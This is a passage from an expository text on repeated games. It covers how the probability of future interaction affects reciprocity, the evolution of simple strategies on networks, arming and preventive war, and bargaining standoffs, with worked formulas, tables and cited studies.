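The fall is largest, relative to the payoff, when cooperation is barely worth its cost. With b = 10 it is about 2 percent.

In the prisoner's dilemma the problem disappears at a moderate δ, and Berg and Kärki (2018), in *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*, find that δ does not have to be very high to reach every reasonable payoff in many other two-player games with two moves each. But Yamamoto (2010), in *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, constructs an example in which the set of equilibrium payoffs has holes no matter how high δ is. If players do not randomize, the set also fails to grow steadily with δ. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the folk theorem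 without a signal in *The Dispensability of Public Randomization*. The two results are compatible because how close δ has to be to 1 depends on which payoffs the players want to reach.

### Who gains when Ann's payoff falls

The fall in Ann's best payoff is much less serious for reciprocity than the failures of punishment among strangers or under private signals, because Bob's threat to defect works whenever δ is at least 1/2. Every efficient schedule that is an equilibrium at a lower δ remains one at a higher δ, and only its payoffs change.

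As δ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, Ann's best payoff falls by 0.2 and Bob's share under the same schedule rises by 0.4. A longer relationship limits how much she can extract from him until she can defect a second time.

The highest payoff the two players can get equally never falls as δ rises. It is 0 when δ is below 1/2 and 1 when δ is at least 1/2, because two grim-trigger players can then cooperate in every round. Players who want to split the gains evenly therefore lose nothing when δ rises, with or without a signal. Only a player who wants the largest possible share has a reason to prefer δ = 0.5 to δ = 0.7.

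## Non-monotone responses in evolving populations of simple strategies

In an evolving population, the continuation probability δ affects how every strategy fares against every other, and therefore which partners a reciprocator is likely to meet. A higher δ can then make cooperation harder to evolve even when no threat has weakened. Sun, Su and Wang found such a case in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*. They compare classes of strategies by the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation. This ratio falls steadily as δ rises in every class except deterministic reactive-1 strategies, which include tit for tat. For that class, the ratio is lowest at a δ of about 0.9 and rises slightly after that.

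### Who copies whom

In these models, people occupy the nodes of a network and play repeated donation games with their neighbours. Occasionally someone copies a neighbour's strategy. Selection is weak, so they are only slightly more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. New strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives.

In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) worked out how network structure affects the evolution of cooperation in a single-round game. When someone gives up a strategy, that person's neighbours compete to replace it with their own, so a cooperator's rivals are two steps away. Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more, on average, than someone two steps away. This can happen because people copy their neighbours, so a cooperator's neighbours are more likely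 to be cooperators than a rival's neighbours are.

To measure this, Allen and colleagues trace each strategy back from the person who copied it to the person it came from. Followed backwards, these sources form a random walk on the network, and when two people's walks meet, their strategies have a common origin. Write t₁, t₂ and t₃ for the average time two walks take to meet if they start one, two or three random steps apart. Selection favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so the ratio b/c must exceed

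τ = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The difference t₃ − t₁ reflects how much more often a cooperator receives help than a rival does, and t₂ reflects how much more often the cooperator gives it.

For a network of N people with k neighbours each, the meeting times in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) give τ = (N−2)/(N/k−2). With 50 people and ten neighbours each, τ is 16. In a very large network, τ is close to k. On a star, where everyone is linked only to one central person, t₃ equals t₁ and τ is infinite. If everyone is linked to everyone else, τ is −(N−1). A negative τ means that selection cannot favour cooperation in a one-round game, however large the benefit, but may favour spite, which is paying a cost to harm others. Of the 1.3 million random networks that Allen and colleagues generated, 29 percent did not have a positive τ.

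### One number for a class of strategies

Repeated games allow more strategies than cooperating and defecting. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, review the rule for comparing any two of them. Let π(k,j) be the payoff of a player who uses strategy k against one who uses j. Under weak selection, k is more common than j in the long run if

σπ(k,k) + π(k,j) > π(j,k) + σπ(j,j).

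The coefficient σ depends on the network, and Allen and colleagues' results imply that it equals (τ+1)/(τ−1). In a large population where everyone meets everyone, σ = 1. With several strategies and rare mutations, at most two strategies are present at any time, and each strategy's frequency depends on the sum of its comparisons with all the others.

In the donation game, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. Let x(k,j) be the expected number of rounds in which a k-player cooperates with a j-player, divided by the expected length of the game, and let C(k) be x(k,k), the cooperation rate among players who all use k. Two k-players earn (b−c)C(k) each. When a k-player meets a j-player, every extra act of cooperation by the k-player costs them c and gives the other b. Strategy k therefore beats j if

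σ(b−c)(C(k) − C(j)) > (b+c)(x(k,j) − x(j,k)).

The left-hand side is what k-players gain by cooperating more among themselves, and the right-hand side is what they lose by cooperating more than the j-players they meet.

When k replaces j, the population's cooperation rate changes by C(k) − C(j). Multiplying the inequality by this difference and adding up all pairs shows when selection raises average cooperation above the level it would have if payoffs did not matter. The condition is σ(b−c)V > (b+c)W, where

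- V is the sum over all pairs of (C(k) − C(j))²
- W is the sum over all pairs of (C(k) − C(j))(x(k,j) − x(j,k)).

With r = W/V and L = (1+r)/(1−r), the condition becomes

b/c > (Lτ+1)/(τ+L),

which is Sun, Su and Wang's threshold. It holds for networks with τ above 1 or below −L. The network enters only through τ, and the strategies, δ and any mistakes enter only through L. A lower L is better for cooperation.

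When τ is very large, positive or negative, the threshold is close to L, so L is roughly the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs in a large population where everyone meets everyone. In a one-round game, a cooperator who meets a defector loses the whole difference between them, so r is 1, L is infinite and the threshold is τ. With repetition, the threshold for a network with τ above 1 is lower than both τ and L.

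The smallest interesting class contains only always defect and tit for tat. Tit for tat cooperates with a defector only in the first round, which is a share 1 − δ of the expected game, so r = 1 − δ and L = 2/δ − 1. The condition b/c > L is equivalent to δ > δ* = 2c/(b+c), where δ* is the threshold that Blonski and colleagues proposed for people in experiments.

Adding always cooperate gives defectors someone to exploit, and L becomes 4/δ − 1, which still falls steadily from 7 at δ = 0.5 to 3 at δ = 1. Zhang, Liu and Sun (2016), in *Impact of migration on the multi-strategy selection in finite group-structured populations*, studied the same three strategies in games with a fixed number of rounds, where people play within groups and migrate between them. They also found that more rounds always help cooperation. Fixed and random lengths give the same L if the expected number of rounds is the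 same, because none of the three strategies depends on how many rounds remain.

### Eight strategies

The deterministic reactive-1 strategies are the eight whose mutations García and Traulsen studied. The table lists the three instructions that make up each one.

| Strategy | First move | Reply to C | Reply to D | C(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | 1 |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | 1 |
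| Cooperate first, then reverse | C | D | C | 1/(1+δ) |
| Cooperate once, then defect | C | D | D | 1−δ |
| Defect once, then cooperate | D | C | C | δ |
| Suspicious tit for tat | D | C | D | 0 |
| Defect first, then reverse | D | D | C | δ/(1+δ) |
| Always defect | D | D | D | 0 |

A reversing player does the opposite of what the partner did last. Two reversing players who start by cooperating both cooperate in odd rounds and both defect in even rounds, which gives 1/(1+δ).

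Of the eight strategies, four ignore the partner after the first round, two copy the partner and two do the opposite. When strategies k and j meet, the difference between their cooperation rates, x(k,j) − x(j,k), is a multiple of C(k) − C(j), and that multiple depends only on how the two respond to each other.

| Pair | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Both ignore the partner | 1 |
| One ignores, one copies | 1−δ |
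| One ignores, one reverses | 1+δ |
| Both copy | (1−δ)/(1+δ) |
| One copies, one reverses | (1−δ²)/(1+δ²) |
| Both reverse | (1+δ)/(1−δ) |

The multiple measures how much the less cooperative player exploits the other. It is close to 0 when a defector meets a copier in a long game, since the copier soon stops cooperating. It is close to 2 when a defector meets a reverser, which cooperates more with a defector than with another reverser. The ratio r is the average multiple over all 28 pairs, weighted by (C(k) − C(j))².

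Adding up the pairs gives

V = 16(1 + δ³ + δ⁴)/(1+δ)² and W = 16(1 − δ² + δ³ + δ⁴)/(1+δ)²,

and therefore

L = 2/δ² − 1 + 2δ + 2δ².

As δ rises, the first term falls and the last two grow. L is 5 at δ = 1 and reaches its minimum of 4.89 at δ ≈ 0.895, which corresponds to about nine and a half expected rounds. These values agree with those Sun, Su and Wang report. L is below 5 for every δ between about 0.80 and 1.

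### Why the last stretch makes things worse

The next table splits V and W by type of pair and compares δ = 0.9 with δ = 1.

| Pairs | V at 0.9 | V at 1 | W at 0.9 | W at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the partner (6) | 3.28 | 4 | 3.28 | 4 |
| One ignores, one copies (8) | 3.64 | 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| One ignores, one reverses (8) | 1.65 | 2 | 3.13 | 4 |
| All other pairs (6) | 2.01 | 2 | 0.21 | 0 |
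| Total | 10.57 | 12 | 6.98 | 8 |

Copiers lose less to less cooperative partners as δ rises, but at δ = 0.9 only 0.57 of W already remains to be saved. The pairs without a copier add 1.59 to W.

Most of this increase comes from two strategies whose behavior changes as the game gets longer. At δ = 0.9, a player who cooperates once and then defects still cooperates in a tenth of the expected rounds, and one who defects once and then cooperates still defects in a tenth. At δ = 1 the opening move no longer counts, so the first becomes a pure defector and the second a pure cooperator. The first then exploits unconditional cooperators and reversers as fully as always defect does, and the second adds one more unconditional cooperator to exploit.

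Removing the two strategies that change after one round leaves L = 3/(2δ²) + 1/δ + 1/2, which falls steadily to 3 at δ = 1. Removing the two reversers instead also eliminates the reversal, and L then falls from 2.75 at δ = 0.9 to 2.6 at δ = 1. So the reversal depends on both kinds of strategy. Neither kind is common among people. The five simple strategies that fit 84 percent of play in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey include no strategy of either kind.

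### How large the effect is

The table shows the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs on the network of 50 people with ten neighbours each (τ = 16) and in a group of seven who all meet each other (τ = −6).

| δ | L | b/c needed, network of 50 | b/c needed, group of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.50 | 5.59 | None is enough |
| 0.7 | 5.46 | 4.12 | 59.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.01 | 3.86 | 29.2 |
| 0.895 | 4.89 | 3.79 | 25.5 |
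| 0.95 | 4.92 | 3.81 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.86 | 29.0 |

On the network, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.895 lowers the required benefit-to-cost ratio by about a third, and raising it further to 1 increases the ratio by less than 2 percent. The same change in L has a larger effect in a small group, where helping a rival is a greater disadvantage. In the group of seven, the required ratio rises by 14 percent between δ = 0.895 and δ = 1. In a group of six, τ is −5, so selection can favour cooperation only if L is below 5, which requires δ between about 0.80 and 1. Even then, the benefit must be at least 211 times the cost.

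A higher threshold doesn't always mean less cooperation. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, selection raises the cooperation rate by an amount proportional to b(V−W) − c(V+W), if fitness depends on the average payoff per round. With b = 6 and c = 1, this amount is largest at δ ≈ 0.95 and about 2 percent smaller at δ = 1. When b is at least seven times c, it keeps growing up to δ = 1, so the reversal affects cooperation itself only when cooperation is less profitable than that.

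All these numbers are for weak selection. Allen and colleagues found in simulations that their one-round formula is accurate for fitness costs of up to 2.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that results for weak selection do not generally carry over to strong selection, and a 2 percent difference in a threshold could easily disappear.

### When players make mistakes

Mistakes make the reversal much larger. Suppose that after the first round, each player makes the opposite move from the one they intended with probability ε. Write h for δ(1−2ε). The same sums over pairs then give

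L = [1 + (1−h²)²(1 + h²/(1−δ)²)]/h²,

which is the earlier formula when ε is 0. The next table uses the network with τ = 16.

| δ | L, no mistakes | b/c needed | L, 1 percent mistakes | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.50 | 5.59 | 8.88 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 | 5.01 | 3.86 | 5.58 | 4.18 |
| 0.9 | 4.89 | 3.79 | 6.28 | 4.56 |
| 0.95 | 4.92 | 3.81 | 8.28 | 5.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.98 | 3.85 | 35.5 | 11.05 |
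| 1 | 5.00 | 3.86 | Infinite | 16 |

With 1 percent mistakes, L is lowest at δ ≈ 0.79, or just under five expected rounds. At δ = 1, the required ratio equals τ, so endless repetition is no better for cooperation than a single round. In a large population where everyone meets everyone and b is ten times c, selection favours cooperation only for δ between about 0.47 and 0.96, or roughly two to 27 expected rounds.

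The reason is that tit for tat cannot recover from a mistake. Two tit-for-tat players who err 1 percent of the time cooperate in 92 percent of rounds at δ = 0.9 and 67 percent at δ = 0.99, and this falls toward 50 percent as δ approaches 1. The opening move hardly matters in a long game, so two suspicious tit-for-tat players, who begin by defecting, approach the same 50 percent from below.

Baek and colleagues had studied the endpoint of this process, infinitely repeated games with mistakes. First moves have no lasting effect in these games, so the eight strategies reduce to four: always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat and reversing. Under weak selection, always defect gains frequency in proportion to c(1−2ε), always cooperate loses the same amount, and the other two neither gain nor lose. These changes don't depend on the benefit b, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour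 cooperation. The reason is that the multiples for tit for tat and reversing average exactly 1, as in a one-round game. Against players who ignore their partner, tit for tat's multiple is 2ε, close to 0, and reversing's is 2 − 2ε, close to 2. The two multiples count equally because both strategies cooperate half the time with their own kind.

Defection can still dominate in this class of strategies when selection is stronger. In one of Baek and colleagues' examples, with 100 players and 1 percent mistakes, the population spends 61.9 percent of its time at always defect. It cycles from always defect to tit for tat, then to always cooperate, which avoids the feuds that mistakes cause, and back to always defect. The population leaves defection more slowly than cooperation because a tit-for-tat player among defectors has no advantage until there is a second one. In contrast, a single unconditional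 cooperator already does better than the tit-for-tat players around it, and a single defector does better than the unconditional cooperators around it.

### Which strategies the model admits

The sign of the effect near δ = 1 depends on which strategies can arise and which mutations produce them. The table gives L for games without mistakes.

| Strategies | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
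| Always defect, tit for tat | 3.00 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| The same and always cooperate | 7.00 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 3.00 |
| All eight except the reversers | 4.54 | 2.75 | 2.67 | 2.60 |
| All eight except the two that change after one round | 8.50 | 3.46 | 3.21 | 3.00 |
| All eight | 8.50 | 4.89 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| All eight, with mutations that change one instruction | 14.7 | 6.03 | 5.76 | 5.55 |

García and Traulsen consider the set of always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate to be biased. Two of its three strategies always cooperate with their own kind, so a population drifting without selection already cooperates two thirds of the time. An L of 3 therefore means that selection pushes cooperation above two thirds. In the other rows of the table, the level without selection is one half.

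The last row uses García and Traulsen's single-instruction mutations. Under weak selection, this requires weighting the pairs differently, because a strategy competes directly only with the three strategies that one mutation can turn it into. L is higher at every δ in the table, consistent with García and Traulsen's finding that such mutations reduce cooperation. But L now falls all the way to δ = 1, so the reversal disappears even though the eight strategies and their payoffs are the same.

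Other assumptions about mutation can change the outcome even more. When García and Traulsen exchange the positions of two strategies in this scheme, the most common strategy under strong selection becomes one that defects once and then always cooperates. They offer this as an example of what an arbitrary mutation scheme can do, and consider single-instruction changes more natural.

### Reactive-1 and memory-1 strategies

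Memory-1 strategies also respond to the player's own last move, which lets them recover from mistakes without forgiving every defection. Sun, Su and Wang find that in games without mistakes, L falls steadily with δ for these strategies. They also find that, among strategies that remember the same number of rounds, those that respond to both players' moves usually do better when mistakes are rare and δ is high. Strategies that respond only to the partner's moves do better when mistakes are frequent or games are short.

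In Baek and colleagues' infinitely repeated games, win-stay, lose-shift becomes the most common of the 16 deterministic memory-1 strategies under weak selection if the cost of cooperation, c, is less than about 0.46 times the benefit, b. With stronger selection and a low cost, the population spends 26.0 percent of its time at win-stay, lose-shift and 10.9 percent at always defect. With a high cost, the shares are 7.8 and 26.6 percent. When the cost is low and selection is very strong, the population spends nearly all of its time at win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy succeeds where tit for tat fails because it recovers quickly from mistakes, however long the game lasts.

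*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* simulates finite games with memory-1 strategies. At δ = 0.96, or 25 expected rounds, the results are much the same as in an infinitely repeated game, and further simulations suggest that this holds from about ten expected rounds upward. In shorter games, cooperation is unlikely to evolve. *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) similarly reports that more expected rounds lead to more cooperation in games with several players.

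Reactive strategies can also keep some of their advantage in long games if players may randomize, which makes generous tit for tat available. Baek and colleagues find that when the cost of cooperation is low, randomizing helps cooperation among reactive strategies but hurts it among memory-1 strategies. It hurts in the memory-1 case because it lets in imprecise versions of win-stay, lose-shift, which take longer to recover from mistakes and are easier for defectors to exploit.

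When mutants are drawn at random under weak selection, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift does best among memory-1 strategies as long as c is less than about 0.45b. At intermediate costs above that, the most favoured strategy is, surprisingly, one that cooperates only after it has been exploited. Always defect does better than this strategy in a population that uses it, but a random mutant is almost never exactly always defect. The strategy behaves like always defect against nearly every mutant, but cooperates occasionally with other players who use it. As with the eight reactive strategies, its success depends on which opponents happen to arise.

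## When a longer future raises the stakes of conflict

The last premise in the case for a higher δ, that the stakes stay the same as δ rises, fails when one player can permanently weaken the other. The results on arming and war below concern this different game, in which the loser cannot retaliate, so they do not change the thresholds for reciprocity.

### Arming for a lasting advantage

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, study two players who divide their resources between production and arms. Whoever arms more gets a larger share of what both produce, and winning now brings an advantage later.

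In a simplified game that shows the mechanism, Ann and Bob each have 10 units, which they can turn into goods or arms. Each player's share of all the goods equals their share of all the arms. A second round takes place with probability δ, and each player's chance of controlling it also equals their share of the arms. The player who controls it has all 20 units and needs no arms.

Suppose both have a units of arms. One more unit raises Ann's share by 1/(4a). That share applies to the goods, 20 − 2a, and to the expected second round, 20δ. The extra unit costs her half a unit of goods, because Bob would have taken the other half. She stops arming when

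(20 − 2a + 20δ)/(4a) = 1/2, so a = 5 + 5δ.

| δ | Arms per player | Goods produced in round one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 1 |

Without arms, the players would produce 20. Skaperdas and Syropoulos find that the inefficiency rises with how much the players value the future, how much resources can grow, the size of the initial resources and the effectiveness of conflict. Each of these also raises spending on arms in the simplified game. Growth makes the second round more valuable, larger initial resources leave more to fight over, and more effective arms bring a larger share per unit.

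In the simplified game, the waste is always half of the two rounds' expected resources, so a higher δ increases the resources at stake and the amount wasted, but not the proportion wasted. Players cannot settle in either this game or the original model, so neither can show whether Ann and Bob would fight if they could agree on a division instead.

### When peace has a price

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, add the option to settle. They assume that adversaries cannot sign long-term contracts to disarm, and that open conflict changes the parties' relative strength in a way that a settlement does not. Settling therefore means an armed peace, in which both sides spend resources on arms in every round.

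Suppose Ann and Bob share 10 units per round and each spends 1 on arms to keep the other honest, so peace is worth 4 to each. A fight destroys 4 of the 10 units in the round in which it takes place. Each wins with probability 1/2, and the winner takes all 10 units in every later round without needing arms. In the round of the fight, each expects 3 units minus the cost of arms, or 2. In each later round each expects 5. Fighting therefore costs 2 now and brings 1 more in every later round. It pays if

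2 ≤ 1 × δ/(1−δ),

or δ ≥ 2/3. The inequality has the same form as grim trigger's condition, with a one-time amount on the left and a stream of later payoffs on the right. For grim trigger, the stream rewards restraint. Here it rewards fighting.

Mutual disarmament would give each player 5 per round without a fight. The usual way to sustain it is to threaten retaliation, but an eliminated player cannot retaliate. McBride and Skaperdas accept that disarmament may be an equilibrium in some such settings. In those cases it is likely to coexist with the conflict equilibrium for at least some values of δ, so a higher δ does not clearly favour peace.

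They see the same structure in lawsuits. A court ruling can strengthen the winner's property rights for years, while an out-of-court settlement may invite the next claimant. They also think it helps explain why civil wars last more than seven years on average, even though the two sides should know each other's strength by then. This is an interpretation of history, though, and many other things also prolong civil wars.

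They also ran a laboratory experiment that ended games at random, as Dal Bó's did. Participants chose between a certain payoff from settling and an uncertain one from conflict. They chose conflict more often as the continuation probability rose, and the difference was clearest in comparison with one-round games.

### A rival who is getting stronger

In a second experiment, the political scientist Dustin Tingley independently tested a different reason for conflict. *The Dark Side of the Future* uses a model of preventive war that James Fearon published in 1995. In each round, player A proposes how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B accepts or rejects the proposal. If B rejects it, they go to war, represented by a lottery. Both pay 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole resource in every later round. A's chance of winning is 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent from the second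 round on.

B's position is therefore about to get worse. From round two, A needs to offer only enough to make B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is 0.3 − 0.2(1−δ) per round. A might want to promise more to avoid a war in round one, but once A is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. The most A can do is give B the entire resource in round one. The table compares that best possible peace with an immediate war.

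| δ | B's total from war in round one | B's total if A gives up all of round one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 2.13 | 1.56 |

Above δ = 0.5, B fights no matter what A offers. To prevent war at δ = 0.7, A would have to give B 1.57 in the first round, but there is only 1 to divide. McBride and Skaperdas point out that conflict in Fearon's model depends on this limit on transfers, while conflict in their own model does not.

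Tingley recruited 72 students, half of whom played at δ = 0.3 and half at δ = 0.7. In each session of twelve, participants met every other person once, then repeated the schedule. The model predicts that at δ = 0.3, A offers 0.73 and no first-round offer is rejected, while at δ = 0.7 every offer is rejected. The actual rejection rates were much closer together.

| First-round offers | Schedule | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 |
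|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 55% | 54% |
| All | Second | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more | Second | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the difference appeared only with experience, and even then it was only borderline significant (one-sided p = 0.08). It was much clearer among generous offers, which matters because people offered more at δ = 0.7, hiding part of the effect. At δ = 0.3, the average offer in the second schedule was only 0.63, below the 0.73 that B should demand, so many of the rejections there were consistent with the theory.

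The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect, but it has no treatment in which the players' strength stays constant. War costs the two players 0.4 in total, which is 28 percent of the resource's expected total value at δ = 0.3 and 12 percent at δ = 0.7. Some participants may have fought more at the higher δ simply because the cost of war looked small compared with what they could win.

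In both experiments, conflict lets a player end the relationship, so neither shows people becoming worse at reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, where a defector still faces the same partner in the next round, experienced players cooperated more as δ rose.

### Holding out for better terms

Even when reciprocity works perfectly, people can still argue about what to reciprocate. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models this in two stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, with each holding out until one concedes. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the payoffs for mutual cooperation and grim trigger enforces the deal.

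The enforcement stage follows the usual rule. Let a be what a state earns by cheating until the other detects it, c the cost of mutual defection, and δ the weight on payoffs one detection lag later. A deal holds if, for each state,

δ ≥ (a − the state's share)/(a + c).

This is grim trigger's threshold, (T−R)/(T−P), in different notation. Suppose a = 2, c = 1, and the negotiators are Ann and Bob. Ann prefers a deal that gives her 0.9 per month and Bob 0.1. Bob prefers one that gives him 0.6 and Ann 0.4. Bob would cheat on Ann's deal unless δ is at least 0.63, while Ann would keep to Bob's deal if δ is at least 0.53.

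Between those two values, only Bob's deal can hold, so Ann gains nothing by waiting and accepts it at once. Above 0.63, both deals can hold, and each player has a reason to wait for the other to give in. Suppose the players discount the future at a rate of r per month, so that δ is e^(−r) if detection takes a month. Each month without a deal, Ann gives up the 0.4 she would get by conceding and also pays 1. If Bob concedes, she gains 0.5 per month from then on, worth 0.5/r in total. She is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding if Bob concedes at a rate of 1.4r/0.5 = 2.8r per month. The same calculation for Bob gives a rate of 2.2r for Ann. The standoff ends at their combined rate of 5r, so it lasts 1/(5r) months on average.

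| δ | Deals that hold | Average standoff | Payoffs per month (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.53 | Neither | No serious bargaining | −1, −1 |
| 0.53 to 0.63 | Bob's | None | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 0.9 | Both | 1.9 months | 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.99 | Both | 20 months | 0.4, 0.1 |

The payoffs in the last two rows are normalized and include the standoff. Each player gets only what conceding immediately would have brought, so the joint payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 once both deals can hold. Raising δ further lengthens the standoff and the relationship in the same proportion. If δ reflects the chance that the relationship ends, the probability that it ends before the players agree is one in six at either δ. The longer delay matters most to someone who cares about the next few years. An observer who watches two such negotiations for five years should expect the one at δ = 0.99 to be stuck for more of that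 time.

Fearon's own example assumes a larger loss from disagreement. If each state loses five times the difference between the two deals by not cooperating, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, the chance that they agree within a year is about 63 percent. With a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the same formula gives a chance of about 10 percent.

These figures describe the worst case. In other equilibria, one side concedes immediately with some probability, and the delay is shorter. The result also assumes only two possible deals. If the states know each other's costs and can propose any compromise, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement at any δ. If they don't know each other's costs, predictions differ between models. In some, a state may hold out to show that its costs are low, and a patient state has to hold out longer to be convincing. In others,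 delay disappears as waiting becomes less costly.

Fearon offers some historical evidence. States often settle short-term arrangements quickly, such as joint intervention in currency markets, while Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. He also reads the early Cold War arms race as a standoff over terms, citing a 1955 memo in which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up. But he calls his assessment preliminary, because it is hard to measure how much leaders value the future. Territory may also be hard to divide for reasons unrelated to patience.

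Here, a higher δ makes it harder for the two sides to choose between cooperative arrangements, but not to enforce them. The same problem can arise in any long relationship, because the folk theorem covers many arrangements that both sides prefer to permanent defection but rank differently.

### Longer relationships and shorter gaps

In Fearon's model, δ rises if the players value the future more or detect cheating sooner. Both changes make a deal easier to enforce, but only the first lengthens a standoff, because the expected delay depends on the discount rate r and not on the detection lag. Outside his model, too, partners can raise δ by staying together longer or by meeting more often. If the chance of a relationship ending is 1 percent a month, δ is 0.99 for partners who decide monthly and 0.995 for those who decide twice a month.

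Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before players receive information. When players can see each other's moves perfectly, all three changes have the same effect on the thresholds for cooperation. When monitoring is imperfect, their effects differ, and more frequent play can hurt cooperation.

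This result does concern reciprocity, as Wolitzky's example of two partners illustrates. The partners see only their joint results, and each earns 2 if both work. Suppose successes come at random, averaging two a month if both work and one a month if one shirks. The strongest evidence of shirking is then a period with no success. The probability of a month without success is 14 percent if both work and 37 percent if one shirks, a ratio of 2.7. For a quarter of a month, the probabilities are 61 and 78 percent, and the ratio is only 1.3.

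The punishment must raise a shirker's expected loss by 1, the gain from shirking. Partners who both work also suffer it by chance. If the evidence is ℓ times as likely under shirking, their expected loss from undeserved punishment is 1/(ℓ−1). The best payoff they can reach, if both always make the same choice, is therefore

2 − 1/(ℓ−1),

provided that δ is high enough. With Wolitzky's original probabilities, ℓ is 5 and the payoff is the 1.75 given earlier.

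The next table also covers partners who learn only whether an accident has happened. Accidents occur at a rate of 0.1 a month if both work and 0.5 if one shirks. The relationship has a 1 percent chance of ending each month throughout.

| Time between decisions | δ | Best payoff, judging by successes | Best payoff, judging by accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.98 | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| One month | 0.99 | 1.42 | 1.68 |
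| Half a month | 0.995 | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| A quarter of a month | 0.9975 | 0 | 1.73 |

When partners judge each other's effort by successes, meeting more often raises δ but destroys cooperation. A short period without a success is normal even when both work hard, so the partners punish each other too often even though neither has shirked. Partners who watch for accidents instead lose nothing by deciding more often, because an accident remains about five times as likely under shirking however short the period.

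Lowering the chance that a relationship ends from 1 percent a month to 0.1 percent makes it last longer on average without changing the payoffs in the table. The laboratory experiments on the prisoner's dilemma raised δ by making another round more likely, so they are evidence about longer relationships, not more frequent play.

Partners who have to decide often can recover some of the loss by looking at results less often. Suppose they choose every quarter of a month but learn about successes only every two months, and punish only if a whole two-month period passes without one. The hardest deviation to deter is shirking for one of the eight intervals, which gains an eighth as much as shirking throughout and makes two months without a success 1.28 times as likely. The best payoff is about 1.56, compared with 0 when they see the results before every decision.
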